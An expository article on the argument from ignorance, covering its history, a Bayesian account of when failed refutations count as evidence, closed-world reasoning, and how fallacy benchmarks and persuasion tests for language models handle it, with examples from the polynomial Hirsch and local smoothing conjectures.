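# Testing whether language models treat unrefuted claims as established facts

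## What an argument from ignorance is and how a model could commit one

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. It is an informal fallacy, which means the error depends on the argument's content as well as its form. Language models learn from human writing, in which the argument is common, and people now ask them questions about science, law and philosophy that the evidence does not settle. Researchers can test whether the models treat an unrefuted claim as an established fact.

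Mathematics offers clear examples because a proof or a counterexample settles the question. One involves polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cube and the pyramid. A polytope's diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to get from any corner to any other. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked George Dantzig whether a polytope in *d* dimensions with *n* facets (flat sides) always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. This is true of a cube, which has six sides in three dimensions and a diameter of three. Kim and Santos (2009) collected the results for and against in *An update on the Hirsch conjecture* and found little on either side. Santos announced a counterexample on 10 May 2010, according to *The Hirsch conjecture*.

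Mathematicians then turned to a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter of every polytope. In 2010, the mathematician Gil Kalai ran Polymath3, an open online collaboration that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture and did neither. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026. The disproof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

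The other example had the opposite ending. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that a wave can focus very sharply at an instant but cannot stay so sharply focused for long. While the conjecture was still open, Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* placed it at the top of a hierarchy in which each conjecture implies those below it. A counterexample to a lower conjecture would therefore have refuted local smoothing too, and none appeared. OpenAI announced a proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* on 26 October 2026.

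So anyone who concluded in September 2026 that both conjectures were true because neither had been refuted would have been right about local smoothing and wrong about Hirsch. Kalai's own problems also split between true and false. On the day of the Hirsch disproof, OpenAI also released a proof of the Erdős–Rado sunflower conjecture, which one of Kalai's later Polymath projects had tried to solve.

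The Hirsch case also shows that a long period without a refutation can be weak evidence for a conjecture. No single polytope can refute the polynomial version, because some polynomial is always large enough to cover it, so people could have examined polytopes one at a time forever without refuting it. A refutation takes an infinite family. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, a figure that came from an AI model.

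### The two forms

In the positive form of an argument from ignorance, someone concludes that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. For example, when a parcel disappears from a hallway, a tenant says the upstairs neighbour took it because nobody can show that he didn't. In the negative form, someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it. A landlord does this if a tenant reports that the boiler bangs at night and he decides it is silent because he hasn't heard a recording.

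*Appeal to Ignorance*, an entry in the online fallacy catalogue Fallacy Files, illustrates the positive form with Senator Joseph McCarthy, who presented the US Senate with a list of supposed Communists in the State Department. McCarthy admitted that he had little information on "Case 40" except an agency's statement that "there is nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections", and he used this lack of disproof as evidence.

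An argument from ignorance can take a positive or a negative form, and the two are logically interchangeable. "Nobody has disproved the bound, so it holds" is positive. "Nobody has proved that the bound fails, so it does not fail" is negative, and it draws the same conclusion from the same lack of a disproof. But a language model responds to wording and might accept one of these sentences and reject the other. A result for one form is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a tester has to record which form the test used.

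Plenty of sound reasoning has the same form as the fallacy. A traveller who finds no 3 a.m. bus in the timetable can correctly infer that there isn't one, because timetables list every departure. This inference uses what computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, that whatever a record does not state or imply is false. Fallacy Files gives another exception, that someone who was adopted would probably have learned of it by adulthood, so an adult who has heard nothing can reasonably conclude that they were not adopted. That conclusion is only probable, and how probable depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up if they had been adopted. Both inferences need an extra premise, either that the record is complete or that evidence would have turned up if the claim were true, and the fallacy is to draw the conclusion without such a premise.

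### From Locke's debating move to the textbook fallacy

The Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, probably comes from John Locke, who used it in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) for something narrower than its modern meaning. He used it for one way people get others to give in during a dispute, which is to demand that an opponent either accept the proof offered or give a better one. Suppose a shopkeeper blames a bad month on the weather and asks a doubting partner, "What's your explanation?" The partner has none and concedes. Locke objected that a person's failure to think of a better explanation doesn't show that the other person's is right.

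Locke's version depends on one opponent's ignorance at one moment, while the modern version depends on no one having disproved the claim. Locke's debater also offers a proof, perhaps a poor one, whereas a person who commits the modern fallacy need only cite the lack of a disproof. Logic textbooks such as Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* leave out the opponent and define the fallacy as arguing that a claim is true because it has not been proved false, or false because it has not been proved true.

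Locke's older sense is still useful here because it describes a conversation. A user who tells a chatbot "prove me wrong or admit that I'm right" is using the argument Locke described. A chatbot that concludes that a chemical is safe because a stack of reports is inconclusive is making the modern mistake, without any pressure from a user. A model might give in to the user's argument but avoid the modern mistake, or the reverse.

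### Open, settled and presumed

A question is settled at a stated date if the evidence or proofs available then show that the claim is true or that it is false, and open if they do neither. For example, the original Hirsch conjecture has been settled since 2010, when it was shown to be false.

A presumption is a rule to treat something as true until someone shows the contrary, but it does not establish that the thing is true. It puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it, and that party loses if they don't produce enough evidence. In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence puts the burden on the prosecution, so a jury that hears too little evidence returns "not guilty" without having found that the defendant did not commit the crime. Outside a courtroom, it is often unclear who has the burden, and Fallacy Files points out that debaters with a weak case have a reason to push it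 onto the other side. A model makes an error if it reports a presumption as a finding of fact ("the defendant is innocent, since the charge failed"), even if it applied the rule correctly.

The date in the definition of "open" matters because a conjecture's status can change. In July, *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent* (Black and Xue, 2026) discussed what a proof would have to look like ("incoherent" is a technical term for certain paths on a polytope). Any such proof was ruled out on 24 November, so calling the conjecture open was correct in the summer but wrong by December, even though the facts about polytopes had not changed.

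Whether "open" is the right answer also depends on who has the evidence. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's models produced the local smoothing proof on 18 October and a Lean version existed the next day. The public saw neither until the announcement eight days later. Until then, the public could still correctly call the problem open, even though a few people at OpenAI and the outside experts it consulted before the release knew of the proof. Part of a question can also be settled before the rest. Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019, so a statement in 2020 that local smoothing was open needed the words "in higher dimensions".

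This problem arises constantly with language models because their training text stops at some date. If a model's training text ends in the summer of 2026, it includes many pages that describe the polynomial Hirsch conjecture as open and none that describe it as false. A model that answers "open" in December, without access to newer sources, is out of date but has not argued from ignorance. To separate the two faults, a tester has to state the date in the question or supply the evidence with it.

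Calling a conjecture "open" also doesn't mean that it is as likely to be true as false. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected the polynomial Hirsch conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet on either. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) gave the optimists some encouragement by establishing a polynomial bound for a related kind of walk, which can leave the edges and cut across the polytope. The conjectured bound for ordinary edge walks still turned out to be false.

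Opinion was much more one-sided on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture in computer science about Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The conjecture is, roughly, that for a standard class of formulas every method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 杨 reports that researchers had long taken it to be correct, and hundreds of papers used it as a premise. OpenAI announced a disproof together with the local smoothing proof, and Lean has also checked the disproof.

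Those hundreds of papers did not contain the fallacy. A careful author wrote "if the hypothesis holds, this task takes at least so long", which stays correct even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. It was also reasonable in 2025 to call the hypothesis probably true and give reasons. The mistake was to drop the "if" or to offer the lack of a disproof as proof. The line is harder to draw in the empirical sciences, where no finding is as final as a proof and experts in a field have to judge when the evidence is sufficient. But the same three answers are available there: settled, open with the evidence on one side, and open with no clear lean. A test that allows only "true" and "false" leaves out the last two.

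### What a test can observe in a model

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run it over an enormous body of writing and, after each guess, adjust its internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Later, people or other programs score its answers to sample questions, and developers adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Either stage could lead the model to treat an unrefuted claim as established. If many pages present a conjecture as fact, training on prediction favours the same wording. If graders prefer a firm answer to "nobody knows", their feedback strengthens the habit. Graders who reward caution too much could instead produce a model that calls settled matters open.

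A tester sees only a model's output, and at least four different behaviours are called arguing from ignorance. Two of them can be illustrated with the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was still open as far as the public knew on 1 November 2026. A tester could show a model the argument "nobody has found polytopes that break the bound, so the bound holds" and ask whether it is sound. A model that approves has failed to spot the fallacy in someone else's argument. Alternatively, the tester could ask whether the conjecture is true, present the argument, and ask again. If the answer changes from "open" to "true", the argument has persuaded the model, in the limited sense that the output changed.

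The tester can also leave the argument out, supply notes on the failed attempts to prove and to refute the conjecture, and ask what follows. A model that answers "it is true, since every refutation failed" has drawn the inference unprompted. The last behaviour can occur without a question about the conjecture. A student might ask about the speed of the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimisation problems that in its textbook form moves from corner to corner of a polytope. If the model mentions in passing that a polynomial number of steps always suffices, it has stated an open claim as fact.

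A model's success at spotting the fallacy is little evidence that it avoids committing it. Fallacy exercises are common in textbooks, and a model can learn to attach the label to phrases like "nobody has found" without changing how it handles inconclusive evidence. It may also attach the label to correct reasoning, such as that of the traveller with the timetable. Conversely, a model might seldom commit the fallacy even if it can't name it, as is true of many people.

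A model that accepts a conjecture after a user argues that no one has disproved it may be giving way to the user's insistence. It might have changed its answer just as much if the user had only said "I'm quite sure it's true", so the tester has to apply the same pressure without the argument. A model that keeps its answer may simply have memorised the phrase "open problem" next to the conjecture's name, and might still accept the same argument about an unfamiliar claim.

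An unprompted "true" is similarly ambiguous because it may come from the notes or from something in the training text. The model's written reasoning helps, but a model can give a reason that played no part in producing its answer. Comparing its answers on two sets of notes that differ only in whether they mention the failed refutations gives better evidence. If the model answers "true" more often when the notes mention them, the mention caused the increase. The increase is not necessarily a mistake, since a thorough search that fails to refute a claim can be real evidence for it.

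Stating an open claim as fact is the easiest of these behaviours to observe and the hardest to explain, because outdated text, a dropped "if", a misread question and an argument from ignorance can all produce the same sentence. Learning later whether the claim is true does not reveal which of these led the model to state it as fact. A model that declared both conjectures true in September 2026 would now be marked right on local smoothing and wrong on Hirsch, though neither statement was supported when it was made. Both answers should be judged by what the evidence supported in September.

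## When a failure to refute counts as evidence

Some arguments from missing evidence are good, so judging an answer by what the evidence supported requires a standard. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn proposed one in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004). They argued that textbook examples of the fallacy are weak arguments, not unsound ones. Their Bayesian account treats a belief as a probability and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how much new evidence should change it.

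The main example is a drug that may be toxic. "The drug is toxic, because a test showed a toxic effect" is a good argument. "The drug is not toxic, because no test showed a toxic effect" is an argument from ignorance in the negative form. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, point out that this can also be a good argument if the tests would have revealed a toxic drug's effects. The positive form would be "the drug is safe, because nobody has shown that it isn't", and the calculation is the same for both forms.

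### How far the probability should move

Let *p* be someone's estimate, before the tests, of the probability that the drug is safe. Let *s* be the sensitivity of the tests, the chance that they refute the claim of safety by revealing harm if the drug is toxic. Let *f* be the chance that they wrongly refute the claim if the drug is safe, perhaps because a patient falls ill for some other reason.

The tests can end without a refutation in two ways. The drug may be safe and the tests may raise no false alarm, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *f*). Or the drug may be toxic and the tests may miss the harm, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*). So if no refutation appears, the probability that the drug is safe is

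*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)].

Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05. If the tests would catch a toxic drug nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 0.90. If they would catch it only one time in ten (*s* = 0.1), the result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 0.51. The statement "nobody has found any harm" is true in both cases, but in the second it is hardly a reason to think the drug is safe.

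With no tests at all, *s* and *f* are both zero, because a test that nobody runs can't refute anything. The formula then gives *p* / (*p* + 1 − *p*), which is just *p*. The probability also stays at *p* whenever *s* and *f* are equal. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates this with bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. A lack of tracks is normally evidence that no bear has visited. It is no evidence if the owner never looks, or if a friend staying there always covers the tracks. Examining polytopes one at a time was a similar search for the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, because *s* was zero no matter how many polytopes people examined.

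Evidence from weak tests can add up. Each test that ends without a refutation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*). For the weak test above, this is 0.95 / 0.9, barely more than 1. But fifty such tests multiply the odds by about 15 and raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.94, which is higher than after the single good test. This only works if the tests can fail independently. For example, fifty trials that all stop after a month will all miss a harm that takes a year to appear.

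The starting probability also matters. The usual textbook example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn and Oaksford think this argument is weak because people doubt that any test could detect a ghost and thought ghosts improbable to begin with. If *p* is 0.01, the weak test leaves the probability at about 0.01, and even the good test raises it only to about 0.09. So a failure to refute a claim can be evidence for it even when the claim remains very probably false.

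### What people find convincing

On this account, a test that finds something is usually stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. In the example with the good test, finding a toxic effect makes it about 95% probable that the drug is toxic, and finding none makes it about 90% probable that the drug is safe. In Oaksford and Hahn's 2004 experiment, people also rated arguments from positive results as more convincing. They were more convinced by fifty tests than by one, and their ratings depended on what the person hearing the argument already believed.

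Hahn and colleagues repeated this with other topics and 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Brenda tells Adam that privatising public transport is beneficial, citing an interview in which members of a research body said so. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10. Other versions replaced the research body with passers-by in a television street interview, argued that privatisation was not beneficial, or changed how strongly Adam already believed the claim. The source made by far the largest difference, with ratings averaging 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for the others. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Adam's earlier belief made a difference of only 0.15.

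None of those arguments had the positive form, in which the lack of a disproof supports a claim that something is so, but the second experiment tested it. Each of 72 undergraduates judged arguments about a library book, a hospital procedure, a train stop and a secret treaty. One version of the treaty argument was that the treaty exists because a newspaper article did not say that it doesn't. Arguments of this kind scored 3.36 on average. Hahn and colleagues note that this is significantly above zero, but that is weak evidence because the scale has no negative numbers. The library case is better evidence, since the positive form scored 6.16 and the negative form 4.0, possibly because people expect a catalogue to say when a book is out on loan.

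These ratings show that people respond to roughly the right things, but they can't show that the formula is the right standard. The case for the formula comes from probability theory. Testers can still compare a model's ratings with the students' ratings. A model that rated the library and treaty arguments alike would be worse than the students at telling them apart.

### Complete and incomplete records

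Logicians and computer scientists handle the same problem without probabilities, by asking whether a record is complete. Under the closed-world assumption, the record counts as complete, so if a timetable doesn't list a bus, the bus doesn't run. Under the open-world assumption, anything the record doesn't state or imply is unknown. If medical notes don't mention a penicillin allergy, the patient may not have one, or nobody may have asked.

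Many records are complete only in some parts, and a rule that treats missing claims as false only in those parts is called local closure. For example, a hospital might declare that a patient's file lists every operation it has performed on them, but not that the file contains their full family history. If the file mentions neither an appendix operation nor diabetes in the family, we can conclude that the patient has not had an appendix operation at this hospital, but we don't know whether anyone in the family has diabetes.

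Looking something up in a record is a kind of search, and its sensitivity depends partly on how complete the record is. The chance of finding a refutation is the chance that the record would contain it, multiplied by the chance that the reader would notice it. If the record is complete and the reader is careful, *s* equals 1. The term (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) then becomes zero and the probability becomes 1 (unless *p* was zero), which is the closed-world answer. The open-world assumption leaves *s* unstated rather than setting it to zero, so the only safe answer is "unknown".

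There are degrees of closure between these extremes, as Hahn and colleagues show with the example of a staff picnic. The organiser says that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that Smith is coming, but if everybody has replied, he is coming. Suppose that Smith was as likely to come as not, that he is as likely to have replied as anyone else, and that people who can't come say so when they reply. The formula then gives a probability that he is coming of 0.5 when nobody has replied, about 0.67 when half the staff have, and about 0.91 when nine-tenths have.

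The picnic argument has the positive form. The lack of a refusal in the organiser's inbox supports a "yes" because the inbox contains all, or nearly all, of the refusals, whereas a gap in the timetable supports a "no" because the timetable lists every departure. Concluding that a scientific claim is true because the literature contains no refutation likewise requires reason to think that a refutation would have reached the literature.

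The philosopher Sanford Goldberg uses the term "epistemic coverage" for sources that can support such inferences. As *The epistemology of absence-based inference* explains the idea, a source covers a subject if, for most claims about the subject, a person who relies on the source has evidence for the claim if it is true and none if it is false. Such a source misses few facts and reports few falsehoods, so it has a high *s* and a low *f*.

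### Walton's missing premise

In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton defended many everyday uses of the argument but treated others, such as those in the Salem witch trials and the McCarthy hearings, as fallacies. As in the adoption example, the difference depends on an extra premise that people usually leave unstated. When the argument concludes that a claim is false, the premise is that someone would know if it were true. New evidence can still overturn the conclusion.

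Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, also gives the positive form of the argument: there is no reliable evidence against the claim, it is reasonable to expect such evidence if the claim were false, and therefore the claim is true. Someone who doubts the argument can ask whether the evidence is really missing and whether anyone should have expected it. The second question, which concerns *s*, is usually the important one. If nobody looked for the evidence, the argument has no force. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* treats this type of objection as returning the probability to its value before the argument, which matches the formula's result for no search.

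Critics have found a second, quite different test in Walton's examples. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) contrasts his case of quintozene, a fungicide, with his case of a gun. Nobody has shown that quintozene harms people, and Walton accepts this as an argument that it is harmless because experiments support it. He also accepts that someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should assume that it is. No experiment supports that assumption, but it is reasonable because wrongly treating a gun as unloaded is dangerous. Hinton objects that a careful person infers only that the gun might be loaded, and acts accordingly.

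*Conceptualizing fallacies* also argues that the positive form always fails Walton's first test, because "if the claim were false, evidence would have turned up" contains no positive knowledge. That seems too strong, since once all the staff have replied, the picnic organiser knows that a refusal from Smith would be in the inbox.

Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as an argument from ignorance. For example, someone might conclude from a complete list of World Cup winners that Poland has never won. Hinton says this is not an argument from ignorance, since nothing is missing from the list. Oaksford and Hahn count such cases because they have the same form. A tester who asks a model to label arguments has to choose between these definitions, but the choice doesn't affect a test of what follows from the evidence, because both sides agree that Poland has never won.

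### What is true and what to treat as true

The gun example shows that missing evidence can justify an action without justifying a belief. In *On the Absence of Evidence*, the legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet makes this distinction central to arguments in court. An epistemic use of the argument concludes what is true, and a practical use concludes what to treat as true. Combining this distinction with the positive and negative forms, and with strong and weak conclusions, gives six versions.

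| Type of conclusion | Positive form: no evidence against the claim | Negative form: no evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The claim is true | The claim is false |
| Weak | The claim is plausibly true | The claim is plausibly false |
| Normative | Treat the claim as true | Treat the claim as false |

Tuzet regards the strong versions as fallacies even by the looser standards of everyday reasoning. The weak ones can be reasonable if background knowledge supports them. The normative ones depend on a presumption, such as the presumption of innocence, and are correct only where that presumption applies.

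The McDonnell Douglas rule in American employment law combines the two uses. A rejected applicant can begin a discrimination case by showing that they were qualified and that the employer chose someone of another race. If the employer then offers no evidence of another reason, the court decides for the applicant. This is a practical conclusion in the positive form, but Tuzet points out that it has an epistemic basis. The employer knows best why it made the decision and could easily have produced an innocent explanation, so *s* in the formula is high.

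Tuzet also distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that something is absent. Knowing that there are no footprints in the snow differs from not knowing whether there are any. People describe both situations by saying "there is no evidence that anyone came", and a model can't determine from this sentence which is meant.

### Where the numbers come from

The most common complaint about the Bayesian account is that nobody has exact values for *p* and *s*. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, answer that rough values often suffice, such as a range or a point on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". If someone will say only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the good test (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05) changes the range to roughly 0.51 to 0.99, so the claim is more likely true than false wherever in the range they began. The weak test leaves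 the range at about 0.10 to 0.90.

People with different priors will also end up with different probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford consider this a merit, since reasonable people do disagree when evidence is thin. Two people who agree about *s* and *f* will still agree on how much a failed search should change the odds, and enough data will bring their probabilities together unless one of them started out certain, but there may never be enough. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (Spiegel and Turner, 2011) found that the choice of prior dominated the estimate of how easily life arises. It also found that life's early appearance on Earth is consistent with life being arbitrarily unlikely to arise, although many people have taken it as a sign that life arises easily.

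A prior of 0.5 depends on how the possibilities are divided, so it isn't neutral. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of an urn that contains white balls and coloured ones in unknown proportions, with equal numbers of red and blue among the coloured. Someone who knows nothing more could give white a probability of one half (white or coloured) or one third (white, red or blue). *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) reports a related problem in searches for life beyond Earth. Supposedly agnostic uniform priors almost ruled out an empty result in advance, with only 136 of 100,000 simulated surveys of 25 targets finding no positive signals.

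Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody is ever totally ignorant, and that drawing balls from the urn will correct either starting point. Others conclude that a single probability can't express ignorance. *Frameworks for prior-free posterior probabilistic inference* (2014) uses belief functions, which measure the support for a claim and for its negation separately, so both can be zero. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, proposes imprecise probabilities to block conclusions that seem to follow from ignorance alone. This matters for an open question with no clear lean, because "50%" and "no idea" are different answers.

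The account is hardest to apply to a philosophical thesis. A trial can measure how often a toxic drug makes people ill, but nobody has measured how often philosophers find a good objection to a false theory, and they often disagree about whether an objection succeeds. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that the direction of the evidence can still be clear. The paper considers someone who doesn't know how many good arguments for a thesis exist. It assumes that the thesis is more probable if there are more of them, that people are more likely to find one if there are more, and that failing to find one matters only for what it suggests about their number. Under these assumptions, finding no good argument for the thesis makes it less probable. Applied to the negation of the thesis, the same reasoning implies that finding no good argument against the thesis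 makes it more probable.

Someone who has found no good argument for or against a thesis could use this method to support both sides. Eva and Hartmann accept that this objection severely restricts the method. A person has to count both failures, except in special cases where only one side could have arguments. Belief in green goblins may be such a case, since "disproving" them would normally mean only showing that there is no reason to believe in them. Few disputed theses in philosophy are like that. If a good argument for a thesis would have turned up as readily as a good argument against it, the two failures cancel and the probability stays at *p*. The same is true of a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove or refute, if they tried equally hard at both and had equal chances of success.

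### What a test item has to state

Suppose a test includes the question "No study has shown that this pesticide harms bees. Is it harmless to bees?" without indicating whether anyone has studied the matter. With *p* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.05, the right probability that it is harmless could be 0.5 if nobody has looked, or close to 1 if many good studies have found no harm. Models that answer "probably" and "unknown" may only be making different guesses about the amount of research, and a grader who marks either answer wrong is grading that guess. The best reply may be to ask how much research has been done.

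A tester can avoid this by describing the search. One version of the item could mention a trial with a 90% chance of detecting harm if it existed, and the other a trial with a 10% chance, with the same false-alarm rate in both. If the item also states *p*, each version has a correct probability, though scoring the model's stated probabilities has its own problems. If it doesn't, the tester can still ask whether the result makes the claim more probable, less probable or neither, because that depends only on how *s* compares with *f*. Items about records should likewise state which parts are complete. The benchmarks ClosureBench and CROWN-QA take a similar approach, changing only what the evidence leaves out.

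The question also has to be either about what is true or about what to do, because the two can have different answers on the same evidence. If the law requires a manufacturer to demonstrate that a pesticide is safe and the trials were weak, the answer to "Is the pesticide harmless?" is "unknown", but the answer to "Should the regulator allow its sale?" is "no".

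## Fallacy benchmarks and persuasion tests

Most tests of how language models handle fallacies include no information about how thoroughly anyone searched for evidence. Many give the model a short argument and have it judge whether the argument is sound or identify the fallacy. Others give the model bad arguments to see whether its answer changes. Recognising a fallacy and resisting one are different abilities, and the main benchmarks for them don't score the argument from ignorance separately.

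### Which benchmarks have a label for it

A fallacy benchmark is a collection of labeled arguments, and a model's score depends on how often its labels match the benchmark's. The list of labels therefore limits what the benchmark can measure.

In 2022, Jin and colleagues released LOGIC, a collection of fallacy examples that many later researchers have reused. According to *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023), they gathered the examples from educational websites such as study.com and used Wikipedia to sort them into 13 types. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) lists circular reasoning, false dilemma and ad hominem (attacking the person instead of the argument) among these types, but not the argument from ignorance.

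The fallacy does appear in work that uses these 13 types, but under the name "intentional fallacy". *Reason from Fallacy* (2024) describes this type as a custom category and illustrates it with an argument in the positive form, which begins "Since no one can prove that Peter didn't come". *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) defines the same type as "using subconscious choices to incorrectly support an argument", which has nothing to do with missing evidence. A model's score on such a loose category is weak evidence of how the model handles the argument about Peter.

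Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, combined LOGIC with three other collections, drew up a new list of 23 fallacy types, and relabelled 200 of the texts from scratch. They dropped the intentional fallacy, which they considered too vague or broad, and didn't give the argument from ignorance its own type. An annotator given the argument about Peter would have had to use a label meant for something else or leave it unlabelled.

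The exception is FALLACIES, a much longer list of 232 types that Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took from reference works on fallacies for *A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models*. It defines the argument from ignorance as reaching a conclusion mainly from a "lack of evidence to the contrary", which is again the positive form. The negative form has no entry of its own, and the "argument from silence" entry doesn't cover it, because the list uses that name for drawing a conclusion from an opponent's refusal to give evidence.

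*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a scheme for classifying sentences in the news, covers both forms under "burden of proof bias". Its example comes from an article that attributes doubts about Barack Obama's citizenship to his refusal to release documents. The label is well defined, but the example fits it poorly because it is closer to the argument from silence.

| Collection | Types of fallacy | Type for the argument from ignorance | Non-fallacious items |
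|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC | 13 | No, but "intentional fallacy" can include it | None |
| MAFALDA | 23 | No | 63 of 200 labelled texts |
| FALLACIES | 232 | Yes, positive form | Ten for each type |
| Argotario | 5 | No | Yes |
| Reddit | 8 | No | Yes |

Argotario is a game in which players write fallacious answers for other players to identify, and the Reddit collection consists of online discussions. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) gives the definitions it supplied to models for both. A collection of articles about COVID-19 uses the label "evading the burden of proof" for making a claim without supporting it. A person can do this without arguing that the claim is true because nobody has disproved it.

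### FALLACIES and its twenty items

Some methods for improving language models assume that models can find errors in their own reasoning, and Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether they can. They gave GPT-4 the definition of each of 232 types of fallacy and a randomly chosen theme, and asked it to write a one-sentence argument that committed the fallacy. Experts revised these arguments, then wrote a correct version of each by changing as little as possible. This produced ten fallacious and ten correct arguments for each type, or 4,640 in all.

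The researchers then tested 19 models, mostly in November 2023, by asking whether each argument was correct. Guessing would score 50%. Most models scored between 60% and 80%. GPT-4 scored highest, at 87.7%, though it may have had an advantage because it wrote the first drafts.

Models did much worse when they had to pick the fallacy's name from the full list. GPT-4 correctly named the fallacy in 35.0% of the fallacious arguments. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, told fallacious arguments from correct ones 78.1% of the time but correctly named only 4.2% of the fallacies.

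The appendix defines the argument from ignorance but gives no score for it. The closest figures are for a group of 54 fallacies called "inappropriate presumption", which also contains circular reasoning and the false dilemma. GPT-4 judged 85.2% of the arguments in this group correctly and named 27.8% of the fallacies. Llama2-70B judged 88.2% of the arguments correctly.

The naming figure may make GPT-4 look worse than it was. The same group includes "shifting of the burden of proof" and "proving non-existence" (demanding proof that something doesn't exist instead of offering evidence that it does). A person could reasonably put "nobody can show that ghosts don't exist, so they do" under any of the three, but only one answer would count as right.

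Even a published score for the argument from ignorance would be imprecise, because it would rest on 20 items. If a model got 80% of them right, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.175,

or about 18 percentage points either way. The model's true accuracy on arguments of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 98%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 250 items. A naming score would be even less precise, because only the ten fallacious items count towards it.

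Hong and colleagues also gave the models the name and definition of the relevant fallacy before each argument. This lowered most of their scores. Llama2-70B fell from 80.7% to 55.4%, near the 50% that a model would score by calling every argument fallacious, while GPT-4 barely changed. The prompt mentioned the fallacy even when the argument was correct, so weaker models may have treated the mention as evidence that the fallacy was present.

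### Results from 2026

These models are now obsolete, but newer results don't fill the gap. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turned 33 older datasets into 46 tasks and tested 11 models on them. One task is to assign LOGIC's 13 labels. The main results combine this task with four others under "argument reasoning", such as detecting personal attacks and choosing the unstated assumption that links a claim to its reason.

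GPT-4.1 had the best score in this group, 0.560, when the prompt included four worked examples. Without them, it scored 0.556. These scores are averages of the F1 scores for each label, and a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the proportion of the model's uses of a label that are correct with the proportion of true cases it finds. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and has since replaced it several times.

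Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score to 0.465. Ajjour and colleagues take results like this as a sign that step-by-step reasoning is poorly suited to identifying patterns of argument. But their error analysis suggests that part of the effect came from models failing to give a usable answer, which earns no credit even if the reasoning was going well. Some models didn't follow the instructions about how to answer, and Qwen3-32b often didn't finish its reasoning.

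*Beyond Logical Forms*, from June 2026, uses language models to extract typical patterns for each fallacy, then classifies arguments using those patterns. It relies on LOGIC's 13 types and keeps only the matching types from two other collections, so it also has no separate type for the argument from ignorance.

### Why recognising the fallacy is not enough

LOGIC contains only fallacious arguments, so a model has to identify which fallacy each one contains but never has to decide whether an argument is fallacious. A model can learn to label arguments from ignorance by their stock phrases, and a benchmark like LOGIC would not reveal this even if it had hundreds of such arguments.

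The obvious remedy is to add good arguments that use the same words, such as the staff picnic argument once everybody has replied. FALLACIES comes closest because it pairs every fallacious argument with a corrected version, but how well it does so depends largely on how the experts made the corrections.

In one published example, a rider whose horse's stirrups broke had to walk ten miles in the rain, and argues that the store should therefore replace the stirrups for free. In the experts' corrected version, the store should replace them because they were under warranty. If the experts also corrected arguments from ignorance by replacing the bad reason with a good one, "no study has found that it is harmful" may have become "studies have found that it is harmless". A model could then classify both versions correctly just by checking for phrases like "no study has found". A better correction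 would keep the sentence about missing evidence and add that the search was thorough, which is roughly what tests with matched pairs do.

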